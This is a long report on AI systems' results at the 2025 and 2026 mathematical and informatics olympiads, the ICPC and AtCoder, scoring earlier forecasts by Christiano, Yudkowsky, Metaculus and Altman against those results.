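Both systems were large language models that wrote ordinary mathematical prose, so nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language for them. Google's model explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them before answering. OpenAI's worked for hours without tools or internet access. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had used new general-purpose techniques for tasks whose results are hard to check. Olympiad proofs are hard to check because grading one can take hours.

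Google's result is better confirmed than OpenAI's. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score and said the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. OpenAI chose its own graders, though it published its proofs for anyone to check. For both companies, the outside evidence covers only the proofs. The IMO did not examine Google's system or how the company had used it, and Dolinar said the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

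The mathematician Terence Tao explained why those details matter. He described a hypothetical team leader who gives the students several days, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets all six students work together, hints at promising approaches, or submits only the best of their six solutions. If the results are still poor, the leader quietly withdraws the team. Tao said that students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could then reliably win gold. He declined to comment on any self-reported AI result whose methods the company had not disclosed before the contest.

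Some of his examples apply to the 2025 scores. Google put hints in its model's instructions, and parallel exploration is a little like letting a team confer. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, accepted the objections but thought they mattered mainly for comparing AI systems with each other. Almost all school students would still score zero with nearly all of that help. This is a good reply to anyone who doubts the models could do olympiad mathematics at all, but it is weaker evidence that they matched a student who scored 35 alone with pen and paper.

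Mowshowitz was more impressed by the method than by the medal. AlphaProof could only do mathematics, whereas the 2025 scores came from language models broadly like those behind chatbots. OpenAI's claim to have used general techniques rests on its own description, and Brown said that the company had also gathered and trained on high-quality mathematical data. Even so, neither company's description fits the least flattering explanation of a gold, which is that someone had combined special-purpose solvers for the easy types of problem.

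### Settling the bet and scoring the odds

Before the contest, Christiano had posted the terms on which he would concede. The system had to exist before 15 July 2025 and finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. Only complete solutions would count. The system could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one to submit, and the company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

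Based on the companies' accounts, both scores met these terms. According to a reader's later comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the prediction market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Chance of gold by 2025 | Bits of surprise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 0.95 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 3.6 | 0.85 |
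| XPT domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% | 2.6 | 0.71 |
| Metaculus community | June 2023 | at most 50% | at least 1 | at least 0.25 |

Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, which put him one bit ahead on a logarithmic score. Someone who had trusted them equally and considered the bet a fair test of their judgement would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. Christiano originally made this point in the main text of his post but moved it to a footnote after a reader objected. Neither had thought about the olympiad for more than a few hours, so the bet was a poor test of their broader theories.

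The two forecasts also had different deadlines. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant a system built before the contest. Christiano said he would probably have given 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Using that figure reduces Yudkowsky's lead to about 0.7 bits.

An event with an 8% probability should happen about one time in twelve, so one loss does not show that Christiano's estimate was unreasonable. Before the contest, he had named some likely biases. He knew olympiad problems well, and people tend to overestimate how hard their own field is for a machine. Yudkowsky had also picked the question on which they disagreed most, so Christiano was more likely to be wrong about it. But Christiano did not attribute the whole miss to bias, since public progress in AI mathematics had been near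 the 90th percentile of what he expected.

He was also wrong about which kind of system would win gold. The theorem prover he had worried about reached silver in 2024, and language models won the golds a year later. This weakens the case for some of the conclusions he had planned to draw, because he had expected a gold to be evidence of abrupt progress in a neglected field. By 2025 the largest AI companies were competing on mathematics, and their models had improved quickly but in several steps, on harder and harder tests. In *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, ranked these tests by how long the best humans need per question: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K (a set of school word problems), 1 minute for MATH, 10 for the AIME and 100 for the IMO.

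The XPT superforecasters did worst, scoring 1.9 bits behind the tournament's domain experts, almost twice the gap between the two sides of the bet. They forecast later than Christiano, when one more contest had passed or was about to. That justifies a slightly lower probability than his, but theirs was less than a third of his. Both groups considered the olympiad result the least likely of the tournament's four AI results.

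Metaculus's median forecast of 2028 was two and a half to three and a half years too late. Neither of the 2025 models would have met the open-source condition in Metaculus's later wording of the question.

Wei, a member of OpenAI's team, had not foreseen such rapid progress either. In 2021 his doctoral adviser, Steinhardt, had him forecast AI progress in mathematics up to July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

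Christiano had written in 2022 that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, but by 2025 there was at least a candidate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly in software. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argued that the gold was predictable from the trend in task length. One reader said he had used the trend to predict the result in advance, but another objected that a trend in software tasks would not necessarily apply to olympiad problems.

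A third reader got the opposite forecast from similar figures. Deep Think had scored about 50% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad in May 2025, two months before the IMO. On software tasks, raising a success rate from 50% to 80% is about as hard as handling tasks four times as long. That takes two doublings, or roughly six months, so the trend suggested that Deep Think would not reach 80% in time. A forecast based on the trend could depend on how the forecaster converted a contest into hours of software work.

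### How hard the problems were

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) accepted the scores but argued they revealed very little about new abilities. Its argument starts from difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, whose scale runs from about 5 for the easiest IMO problems to 50 for the hardest.

| Problem | Rating | Subject | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
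| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | Solved it, with long algebra in place of a short geometric step |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | Solved it by laborious calculation |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | Solved it by the usual human route |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Solved it by the usual human route |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | Solved it by the usual human route |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Did not find the right answer |

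A typical contest has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 contest had only one hard problem, which Chen rated 50, a rating given to just two other problems since 2000. The results therefore place the models only within a very wide range, between 25 and 50 on Chen's scale.

Earlier systems had already reached the lower end of that range. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a USA Mathematical Olympiad problem rated 30. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. MathArena, which tests models on new contest problems, also gave the 2025 IMO to models that were already public. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3 in at least one of four tries and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5.

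Problem 1 was the easiest for students, but none of the public models solved it. It concerns a triangular grid with *n* dots along each side, where *n* is at least 3. The contestant must cover all the dots with exactly *n* straight lines. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and the question is how many of the lines can be sunny.

When *n* is 4 or more, at least one line must run along a side. The perimeter of the triangle contains 3*n* − 3 dots. A line that does not run along a side meets the perimeter in at most two places, so *n* such lines cover at most 2*n* dots. For *n* = 4 that is 8 dots out of 9, and the shortfall grows as *n* increases. A line along a side is not sunny, so removing it and its dots leaves a smaller triangle with *n* − 1 dots to a side, *n* − 1 lines and the same number of sunny lines.

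Repeating the step reduces every case to a triangle of six dots and three lines. A contestant can check by hand that 0, 1 or 3 of those lines can be sunny, but not 2. Adding side lines back one at a time extends the answer to every larger triangle.

A student can see the repeated removal in a drawing, and Chen's solution covers it in a single sentence. The Google and OpenAI models' proofs were valid, but they used paragraphs of algebra to prove the same reduction. Epoch AI attributed this to a lack of spatial intuition, and guessed that the experimental models succeeded where the public ones failed because they had more time to find an algebraic workaround.

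Problem 3 suited them better. It concerns functions *f* from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers such that *f*(*a*) divides *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾ for all *a* and *b*. The task is to find the smallest constant *c* such that *f*(*n*) is at most *cn* for every such function and every *n*. Because the condition holds for all *a* and *b*, a solver can learn a lot by substituting convenient values. Setting *a* = *b* = *n* shows that *f*(*n*) divides *n*ⁿ. Substituting primes shows that either *f*(*n*) = *n* for every *n*, or *f*(*p*) = 1 for every odd prime *p*.

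In the second case, suppose that some odd prime *r* divides *f*(*n*). Setting *a* = *n* and *b* = *r* in the condition shows that *f*(*n*) divides *r*ⁿ − 1. Then *r* also divides *r*ⁿ − 1, which is impossible because *r* divides *r*ⁿ. So *f*(*n*) must be a power of 2. A further argument shows that *f*(*n*) is at most 4*n*, and an example reaches this limit, so *c* = 4. Both models took roughly this approach, which is also Chen's. The problem required care more than invention, because each step is the natural thing to try next.

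Problem 6 has no such path. The task is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and every column. Leaving a diagonal uncovered takes 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112. A contestant has to find a clever arrangement that achieves this minimum and then prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles.

A moderately difficult problem that required some creativity would have been more informative. Problem 5 in 2024 was one example. AlphaProof failed to solve it, and one of OpenAI's smaller public models failed in all 100 attempts. The 2025 contest had no comparable problem, so it could not show whether the new models had improved on problems of this type.

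Epoch AI's argument about the difficulty of the problems is convincing, but its own forecast shows that the result was less predictable than the argument suggests. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI gave a 70% chance that AlphaProof or a similar system would win gold, and a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver. It gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either find a notably creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Two language models then solved problem 3, a surprise of 4.3 bits. The problem was unusually easy for its position in the contest, but a forecast should have allowed for that possibility.

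The problems' difficulty ratings affect how much can be inferred from the date of the gold. If a second hard problem had replaced a medium one, the same models might have solved only four problems, which wins gold only in some years. Christiano had raised his estimate in 2021 because of this kind of luck. The bet was about a medal, so Yudkowsky's win stands, but a harder exam could have delayed it by a year even if the models were just as good.

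### Five complete proofs

Even Epoch AI considered the reliability of the results a real achievement. Each model submitted one proof per problem, and all five proofs were complete. MathArena's test of the public models was more generous. It took four answers per problem from Gemini 2.5 Pro, each chosen from 32 drafts in a knockout tournament judged by the model itself. Gemini still left gaps in its proofs for problems 4 and 5.

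Solving all five problems in one contest is much harder than solving each of them some of the time. A system that produces a complete proof 60% of the time, with independent failures, will get all five right in about one contest in thirteen. It needs a success rate of about 87% per problem to have an even chance. The experimental models probably generated and discarded many drafts, but this doesn't make them less reliable, because they had to recognise the good drafts without an answer key or a proof checker.

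Five problems are a small sample, however. A system with a 55% success rate would solve all five about one time in twenty. Luck is less likely because two companies reported the same score, but companies can also withhold bad results, one of the distortions Tao described. The systems also showed this reliability only on problems rated 25 or below. IMO contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, while research can take years, as the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out in a comment that Willison quoted.

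Litt also wanted to know whether the models had submitted wrong answers to problem 6, which he thought would help him judge their usefulness to mathematicians. OpenAI's model had produced no solution. Wei said it "knew" that it did not have a correct one, and that this ability had been an early reason for his team's excitement about the method. A wrong answer can waste more of a mathematician's time than no answer, because finding the error in a plausible proof of several pages can take hours.

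## Perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad

Neither Google DeepMind's nor OpenAI's model solved Problem 6 of the 2025 contest, a tiling problem. Among the 630 human contestants, 569 scored nothing on it and six solved it completely, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025). Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* described a perfect score as a milestone Google and OpenAI had yet to reach. Alexander Wang, a contestant with three IMO golds, said he was "50-50" on whether a machine would get a perfect score the following year.

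Two companies announced perfect scores for their AI systems in July 2026, within a week of the exam in Shanghai. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social-media company RedNote, had scored 42 out of 42. It was the lightest of three models in its family and still in beta testing. The Chinese technology company Huawei announced the same score for its system Celia. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

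The organisers gave the companies the problems only after the students had finished, and set a time limit for submitting solutions. RedNote said the rules banned human intervention during the test and that the organisers graded its proofs. These rules address some of Tao's objections to the 2025 results, such as extra days and hints from a team leader. AFP mentioned no limit on computing power or on how many drafts a system could write before choosing one.

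OpenAI and Google, whose models had won the 2025 golds, were not among the first to announce a score. The chipmaker Nvidia also reported a gold-medal result but did not claim a perfect score. Its *Nemotron-3-Labs-Ultra-Math-SFT* describes a model trained to solve problems and find mistakes in proofs. Nvidia ran the model as part of a larger system.

### Tests outside the contest

Several people tested models on the published problems. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Axiom Math, plus Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot AI. He reported on LinkedIn that all four scored a perfect 42. AFP did not name a grader in its report of his test, and Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so his are the least well supported of the reported perfect scores.

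Anthropic tested its own model, Claude Opus 5, more carefully. The model's *System Card* (2026), published eight days after the exam, describes four separate attempts at each of the six problems, without tools. A panel of three AI models, two of them Anthropic's, marked every proof against a rubric. A proof passed only if all three agreed, and all 24 passed. Human experts then graded one proof per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. The model's training data ended in May 2026, two months before the exam, so it could not have memorised the solutions.

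Cline, which makes a coding tool, compared eight models to find which could earn a gold-medal score for the least money. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) gives each model's score on every problem. Two AI models graded the proofs without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows five of the eight models, with the median student for comparison.

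| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Price of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |
| Median student | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 16 | |

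Cline ran every model several times, fixed faults in its own software along the way, and kept the best score on each problem. Even under these generous conditions, Kimi K3 scored seven points lower than Das had reported. The two tests used different software and probably different graders, and the gap is large enough that no single unofficial score should be treated as a model's true level.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's gold is particularly sensitive to grading. The model scored 30, one point above the 2026 cutoff of 29, with only three complete solutions. The other nine points were partial credit, on which graders are most likely to differ. Two other models in the test also scored 30 with three complete solutions. In his 2021 estimate, Christiano had assumed that a gold would require at least four complete solutions.

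These scores are relevant to the later version of the Metaculus question, which required an open-source system and had a median forecast of April 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters. Its result came three months after that date but was unofficial. RedNote's entry was officially graded but was not public at the time of the exam. Anyone could download a preview version by mid-August, according to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026).

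### The forecast about the hardest problem

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI built before the contest would solve the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, a forecast that did better than his 8% for a gold. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing each paper, but he thought it better to commit to a procedure. He chose problem 6 by default, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

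The second exception mattered in 2024. Problem 6 that year, which AlphaProof solved, was the algebra problem about functions. Problem 3 was a combinatorics problem about a sequence of whole numbers in which, after some point, every term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. Starting from a single 1, the sequence runs 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, so the terms in even positions are all 1 while those in odd positions keep growing. Contestants had to prove that, whatever numbers the sequence starts with, the terms in either the odd or the even positions eventually repeat in a cycle.

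AlphaProof did not solve problem 3, so its 2024 result did not count against Christiano's forecast. Without the exception that made problem 3 the test, only the time limit would have kept the result from counting. AlphaProof solved the problem that students found hardest, but it ran for days. Christiano already had grounds for the exception in 2022, when he wrote that he was most confident about problems that call for an improvised method, which are common in combinatorics.

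In the 2025 paper, problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so neither exception applied and the rule selected problem 6, a tiling problem. Both gold-scoring models failed it. Nobody reported a machine solution to the selected problem in 2022 or 2023 either, so the event did not happen in any of the four years from 2022 to 2025.

The forecast therefore held, with 0.06 bits of surprise and a Brier score of 0.0016. That is a very good score, but Christiano did only slightly better than a less confident forecaster would have. A forecast of 16% would have scored 0.25 bits, about a fifth of a bit more. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this question, so the two men cannot be compared on it.

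Readers of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* had disagreed about how the forecast on the hardest problem related to the one on gold. One thought an AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, because the IMO committee chooses problems that are hard for students, and some of those are easy for machines. The reader's example was problem 3 of 2005, an inequality that a program can prove in one line if it can rewrite an expression as a sum of squares, which is never negative.

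Christiano conceded much of this. He guessed that an inequality of that type had a 2–3% chance of appearing in the hardest slot in any given year, or about 10% over four contests. If one did appear, he thought a serious effort would have perhaps a 50% chance of solving it. Those guesses implied a 5% chance of success by this route alone, above his overall forecast of 4%, though they assumed that somebody would make the effort. He left his forecast unchanged and accepted that such a solution would count against him.

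The former silver medallist who had gone through the 2015 paper had the opposite complaint. He thought gold was much more likely than the other outcome, and that Christiano had put the two probabilities too close together. The 2025 result, a gold without problem 6, fits his ordering, although he had imagined specialised solvers and the systems that won gold were general language models.

AI earned full marks at the next contest, in 2026. A score of 42 includes every problem, so it does not matter which one the rule would have selected. If Christiano's window had run one year longer at the same 4%, he would have lost 4.6 bits, though he would presumably have given a longer window a higher probability. His forecast was right by a single contest, and the obstacle he had identified did not last much longer than his deadline.

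### What a maximum score hides

Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Celia and dots-note-3.0 all scored a perfect 42, so their scores can't be used to rank them. A perfect score shows that a system is good enough to solve those six problems, but a much better system would get the same score. The scores alone therefore can't establish what Das wrote after his test, that the "frontier of AI has officially moved well past IMO math."

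The same limit applies to comparisons with people. A machine with a perfect score of 42 beat 659 of the 666 students in Shanghai and tied with the other seven. The scale by Morris and colleagues defines "superhuman" as outperforming everyone, so a score of 42 can qualify only in a year when no student gets full marks. The machine outperformed 98.9% of the contestants, just short of the 99% needed for "virtuoso". If the problems had been easier and 20 students had got full marks, the same machine would have outperformed only 97%.

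No student solved Problem 3 of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. BestHub's *100k‑Token Natural‑Language Reasoning Enables a 30B‑A3B Model to Reach Olympiad Gold Level* reports that students averaged 0.01 points out of 7 on it and none got more than 5. SU-01, a fairly small language model that repeatedly checks and revises its own proofs, got all 7. However, it lost 7 points on the other problems, for a total of 35 out of 42.

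Even a problem like that has a solution its setters already know, so a contest could in principle show that a machine is better than the best student, but not that it has done something no human has done.

### Time, cost and repeated attempts

Once scores reach the maximum, comparing machines with the best students requires another measure, and the obvious one is time. Machines have become much faster. Google's systems needed two to three days for four problems in 2024, while the 2026 entrants had to submit within a time limit. But elapsed time is a poor measure of how much work a machine does, because a company can run many copies at once. In the four and a half hours a student has, a hundred copies can do 450 hours of work.

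GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect run in Cline's test cost $3.23. At that price, 666 attempts at the exam, one for each student who competed in Shanghai, would cost about $2,150. Scoring 42 reliably would cost more, because that figure leaves out the failed and repeated runs that came before the best one. The low price still supports the part of Steinhardt's forecast that relied on running many copies of a model, because cheap copies can work on many problems at once. It isn't evidence about whether one copy could solve a harder problem than the best student could.

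Consistently perfect scores are better evidence of skill than a single one. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of scoring the full 42 marks on a typical paper and a machine has a 95% chance. Both will score 42 on the same paper almost half the time, so one paper often won't distinguish them. The student has a 3% chance of perfect scores on five papers, while the machine has a 77% chance. A machine could therefore show that it was better than every student at olympiad problems by continuing to score 42 on new papers, even though it can't score higher.

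Anthropic's 24 correct proofs are the best evidence of consistency so far. They rule out the possibility that the model solves such problems only occasionally. But a model with an 88% success rate per attempt would still get 24 in a row about one time in twenty, and it would complete a six-problem paper without error a little less than half the time. Anthropic also replaced attempts that ran out of space before finishing, which happened for one of the solutions. The 24 proofs cover only six problems, with four attempts at each, so they show how reliably the model solves those problems but not how often it would meet one it cannot solve. Measuring that would require another year's paper.

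## Programming contests from AlphaCode to the 2026 finals

A computer can mark a program by running it, whereas somebody has to read an olympiad proof. In most programming contests, the organisers run each submitted program on hidden inputs and check whether it gives the right outputs within time and memory limits. A contestant whose program fails can correct it and submit again. This suits AI systems, which can write and test far more programs in an afternoon than a person can.

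Contest problems are short and exact. A slow method is often easy to find, and the hard part is finding a fast one. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Contestants get a string of up to a million zeros and ones and a second string no longer than the first. They have to find the fewest digits they must change in the second string to make it appear somewhere inside the first. Sliding the second string along the first and counting mismatches at every position gives the right answer. But if the first string has a million digits and the second has half a million, this takes about 250 billion comparisons, and the time limit is three seconds. A contestant who knows the fast Fourier transform, a standard technique from signal processing, can count the mismatches at all positions together in tens of millions of steps.

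The rules differ between contests in ways that affect how well a machine does.

| Contest | Contestants | Format | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | University teams of three, sharing one computer | 12 problems in five hours | A problem counts only if the program passes every test; time and wrong submissions break ties |
| IOI | Individual school students | Three problems on each of two five-hour days | Up to 100 points per problem, with partial credit for easier versions; 50 submissions per problem |
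| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 12 of the world's best programmers | Five problems in seven hours | Points for exact, efficient solutions |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 12 of the world's best programmers | One problem in ten hours | Better solutions earn higher scores |

The heuristic division differs most from the others because nobody can, in practice, find a perfect answer to its tasks. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* compares them to logistics, factory planning and balancing a power grid. A contestant might have to plan routes for a fleet of delivery vans. Any plan that reaches every customer is valid, and shorter routes score more. Contestants spend hours improving their programs, so a score means little unless it is compared with other contestants' scores.

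### The forecast of 80% on APPS

Steinhardt's main forecast for contest programming was the Metaculus median of 2027 for the first system to solve 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS on the first try. The median hardly moved in the next two years. In October 2025, the page for another Metaculus question, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024), listed the APPS question as still open, with a median of 26 May 2027. A quarter of the probability fell before late September 2025 and another quarter after February 2030.

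Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS…* (2022), which covers the easiest problems in the APPS collection, closed in September 2025 and was still unresolved in mid-2026. Metaculus may find it hard to settle because researchers now mostly report scores on newer tests. The APPS problems have also been public since at least 2021, so much of a high score now might come from models having trained on them.

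LiveCodeBench Pro is a better guide. Zheng and colleagues, a team that included olympiad medallists, collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, capturing each one during the live contest, before anybody had posted a solution online. In June 2025, the best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, with one attempt at each and no tools.

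By September 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was solving 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro problems on the first try. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) ran this test themselves and reported the result in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. On LiveCodeBench, an older and easier collection, the best score in Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* was 90.52%. Vals AI stopped testing new models on it because the benchmark was saturated.

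The APPS problems seem unlikely to be harder than this mixture of Codeforces, ICPC and IOI problems. If they aren't, the ability arrived before 2027. The forecast probably came true at least a few months early, though nobody has met the question's terms on APPS itself.

Steinhardt was less accurate about what the milestone would mean. He thought a machine that scored 80% on APPS would be better than all but the very best humans. GLM-5.2 scored 66% on the IOI 2025 problems, or about 396 points, with a single attempt at each problem. The school students needed 438.3 points for gold, but they could submit 50 times per problem, so the comparison disadvantages the model. Even so, a machine can solve 80% of a large set of contest problems and fall short of the best contestants in a hard contest.

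### Gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics

Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) asked about the IOI. A prediction market later copied its terms, which are set out in *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*. The AI had to work within human time limits and without internet access, but it could use unlimited computing power. The problems had to come from the most recent contest, though the AI did not have to compete live.

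OpenAI entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with o1-ioi, a model trained further for programming contests and combined with hand-written strategies for testing and choosing programs. It placed in the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025). OpenAI then gave the same problems to o3, a larger general-purpose model. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, a summary of OpenAI's study, o3 reached gold level without any techniques specific to programming contests.

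Metaculus resolved the question to 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the community's last median forecast of 28 November 2025. The community gave a 25% chance of a gold before 1 March 2025, and so less than 25% by early February, which corresponds to a surprisal of at least two bits.

Later in 2025, OpenAI's system earned a gold-level score on a new exam, ranking sixth when compared with 330 students. OpenAI had announced this result by mid-September, so by this measure the crowd's forecast was only a few months too late. The wider gap between forecast and result comes from a rule that allowed a model to take the exam after the contest had ended.

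OpenAI's 2025 system was simpler than its 2024 system. It used general models, including the one that had earned OpenAI's olympiad mathematics score, to write programs, and another model and a basic rule to choose which ones to submit. OpenAI rose from the 49th to the 98th percentile in a year while dropping most of its contest-specific engineering. This is the best evidence that contest skill can come with broader ability, although it depends on OpenAI's account of how it trained the models.

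### Twelve problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals

In Baku on 4 September 2025, 139 university teams competed in the ICPC World Finals. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit. The best human team solved 11. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, calculated that it would have placed second.

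OpenAI used GPT-5, which was already public, and an experimental model. Both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. GPT-5 produced correct programs for 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the last one on the ninth submission. Each wrong submission on a problem that a team later solves adds a 20-minute penalty, but penalties only break ties between teams that solved the same number of problems.

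Gemini started ten minutes after the students. It solved eight problems in 45 minutes and two more within three hours. One of the ten was problem C, which no university team solved. It required sending liquid through a network of ducts so that all the reservoirs filled as quickly as possible. Each duct could be open, closed or partly open, so there were infinitely many possible settings.

The answer depends on the slowest reservoir, and the best setting is difficult to find directly. Gemini's program gave each reservoir a weight and found the setting with the largest weighted total flow, which is much easier to calculate. If the weights add up to one, this total is never smaller than the best possible flow into the slowest reservoir, so every such choice of weights gives an upper limit on the answer. By the minimax theorem, the lowest of these limits equals the answer.

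The limits form a bowl-shaped surface, so the program could search for its lowest point efficiently. Along each line, it compared two points, discarded the part of the range beyond the higher one, and repeated this on the rest. The program is short once someone has seen that the weights make a hard search easy.

The ICPC confirmed that Google's submitted solutions were complete and correct but did not examine the system behind them. An official judge also graded OpenAI's programs. There is little public evidence of how many parallel copies either company ran or how much computation it used.

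### The forecast of first place

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a talk in Tokyo in early 2025 that o3 was the 175th best competitive programmer in the world and an internal model was around 50th, according to the transcript in *We're doing this new project called Stargate which has about 100 times*. He added that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, also expected AI to overtake people on the competitive-coding benchmark in 2025, according to Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil*.

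A model's world ranking depends heavily on the test conditions, such as the number of attempts allowed. Codeforces gives contestants an Elo rating, and a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating. OpenAI reported a rating of 2,719 for o4-mini when the model could run code and make several attempts. Zheng and colleagues allowed one attempt and no tools, and measured 2,116 for o4-mini-high. The first rating would put a model in the top 0.1% of contestants and the second in the top 1.5%. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the rating of a weaker setting, o4-mini-medium, from 1,793 to 2,334.

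Contest placings are easier to interpret, and by the end of 2025 they were mixed. OpenAI had beaten every student team at the ICPC, come sixth at the IOI, and come second in AtCoder's heuristic final. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, its model worked alone for ten hours in that final under the same rules as the human finalists. The model led for most of the contest before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) put Dębiak's winning margin at about 9.5%. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in AtCoder's algorithm division.

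Before the next finals, the Japanese company Sakana AI won a regular four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, using an agent that drew on several companies' models. Sakana AI reported that the agent found a new algorithm that did better than the organisers' intended solution.

OpenAI won both divisions at the July 2026 finals. For the heuristic division, the organisers had chosen a problem that they expected to favour people. Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was a guess (*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026).

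The algorithm final was closer to a fair test of reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system scored 8,300 and the best human 4,300. The system solved problems A, B and C in under an hour, then failed repeatedly on D and E before solving D after about three hours and E later. No person solved C or E, so the problems that were hard for people only partly overlapped with those that were hard for the system.

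Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program for running it at scale. It had no internet access. He thought the company's systems from six months earlier could not have solved most of the problems. OpenAI sponsored the event, so independent accounts are useful. Dębiak, who followed the contest problem by problem and had beaten OpenAI a year earlier, is a good source for one.

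| Forecast | Date or chance given | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins a Codeforces contest in 2024 (Metaculus) | 1% | No win | 0.01 bits |
| IOI gold (Metaculus, last forecast) | Median November 2025 | February 2025 | Almost ten months too slow |
| 80% on competition-level APPS (Metaculus, June 2023) | Median 2027 | Open; similar ability by September 2026 | Probably too slow |
| First place in competitive programming (Altman, early 2025) | "Maybe" by the end of 2025 | July 2026, at AtCoder | Almost seven months too fast |

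Altman's forecast was more accurate if an ICPC win counts, since OpenAI achieved that in September 2025. But he was talking about the best competitive programmer in the world, and the ICPC is for students. He had also seen unreleased models and ran the company trying to make the forecast come true. With those advantages, an error of almost seven months on a forecast of less than a year is not especially good. Because he said "maybe", the forecast can't be properly scored.

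### How NVIDIA's system passed the best human at the IOI

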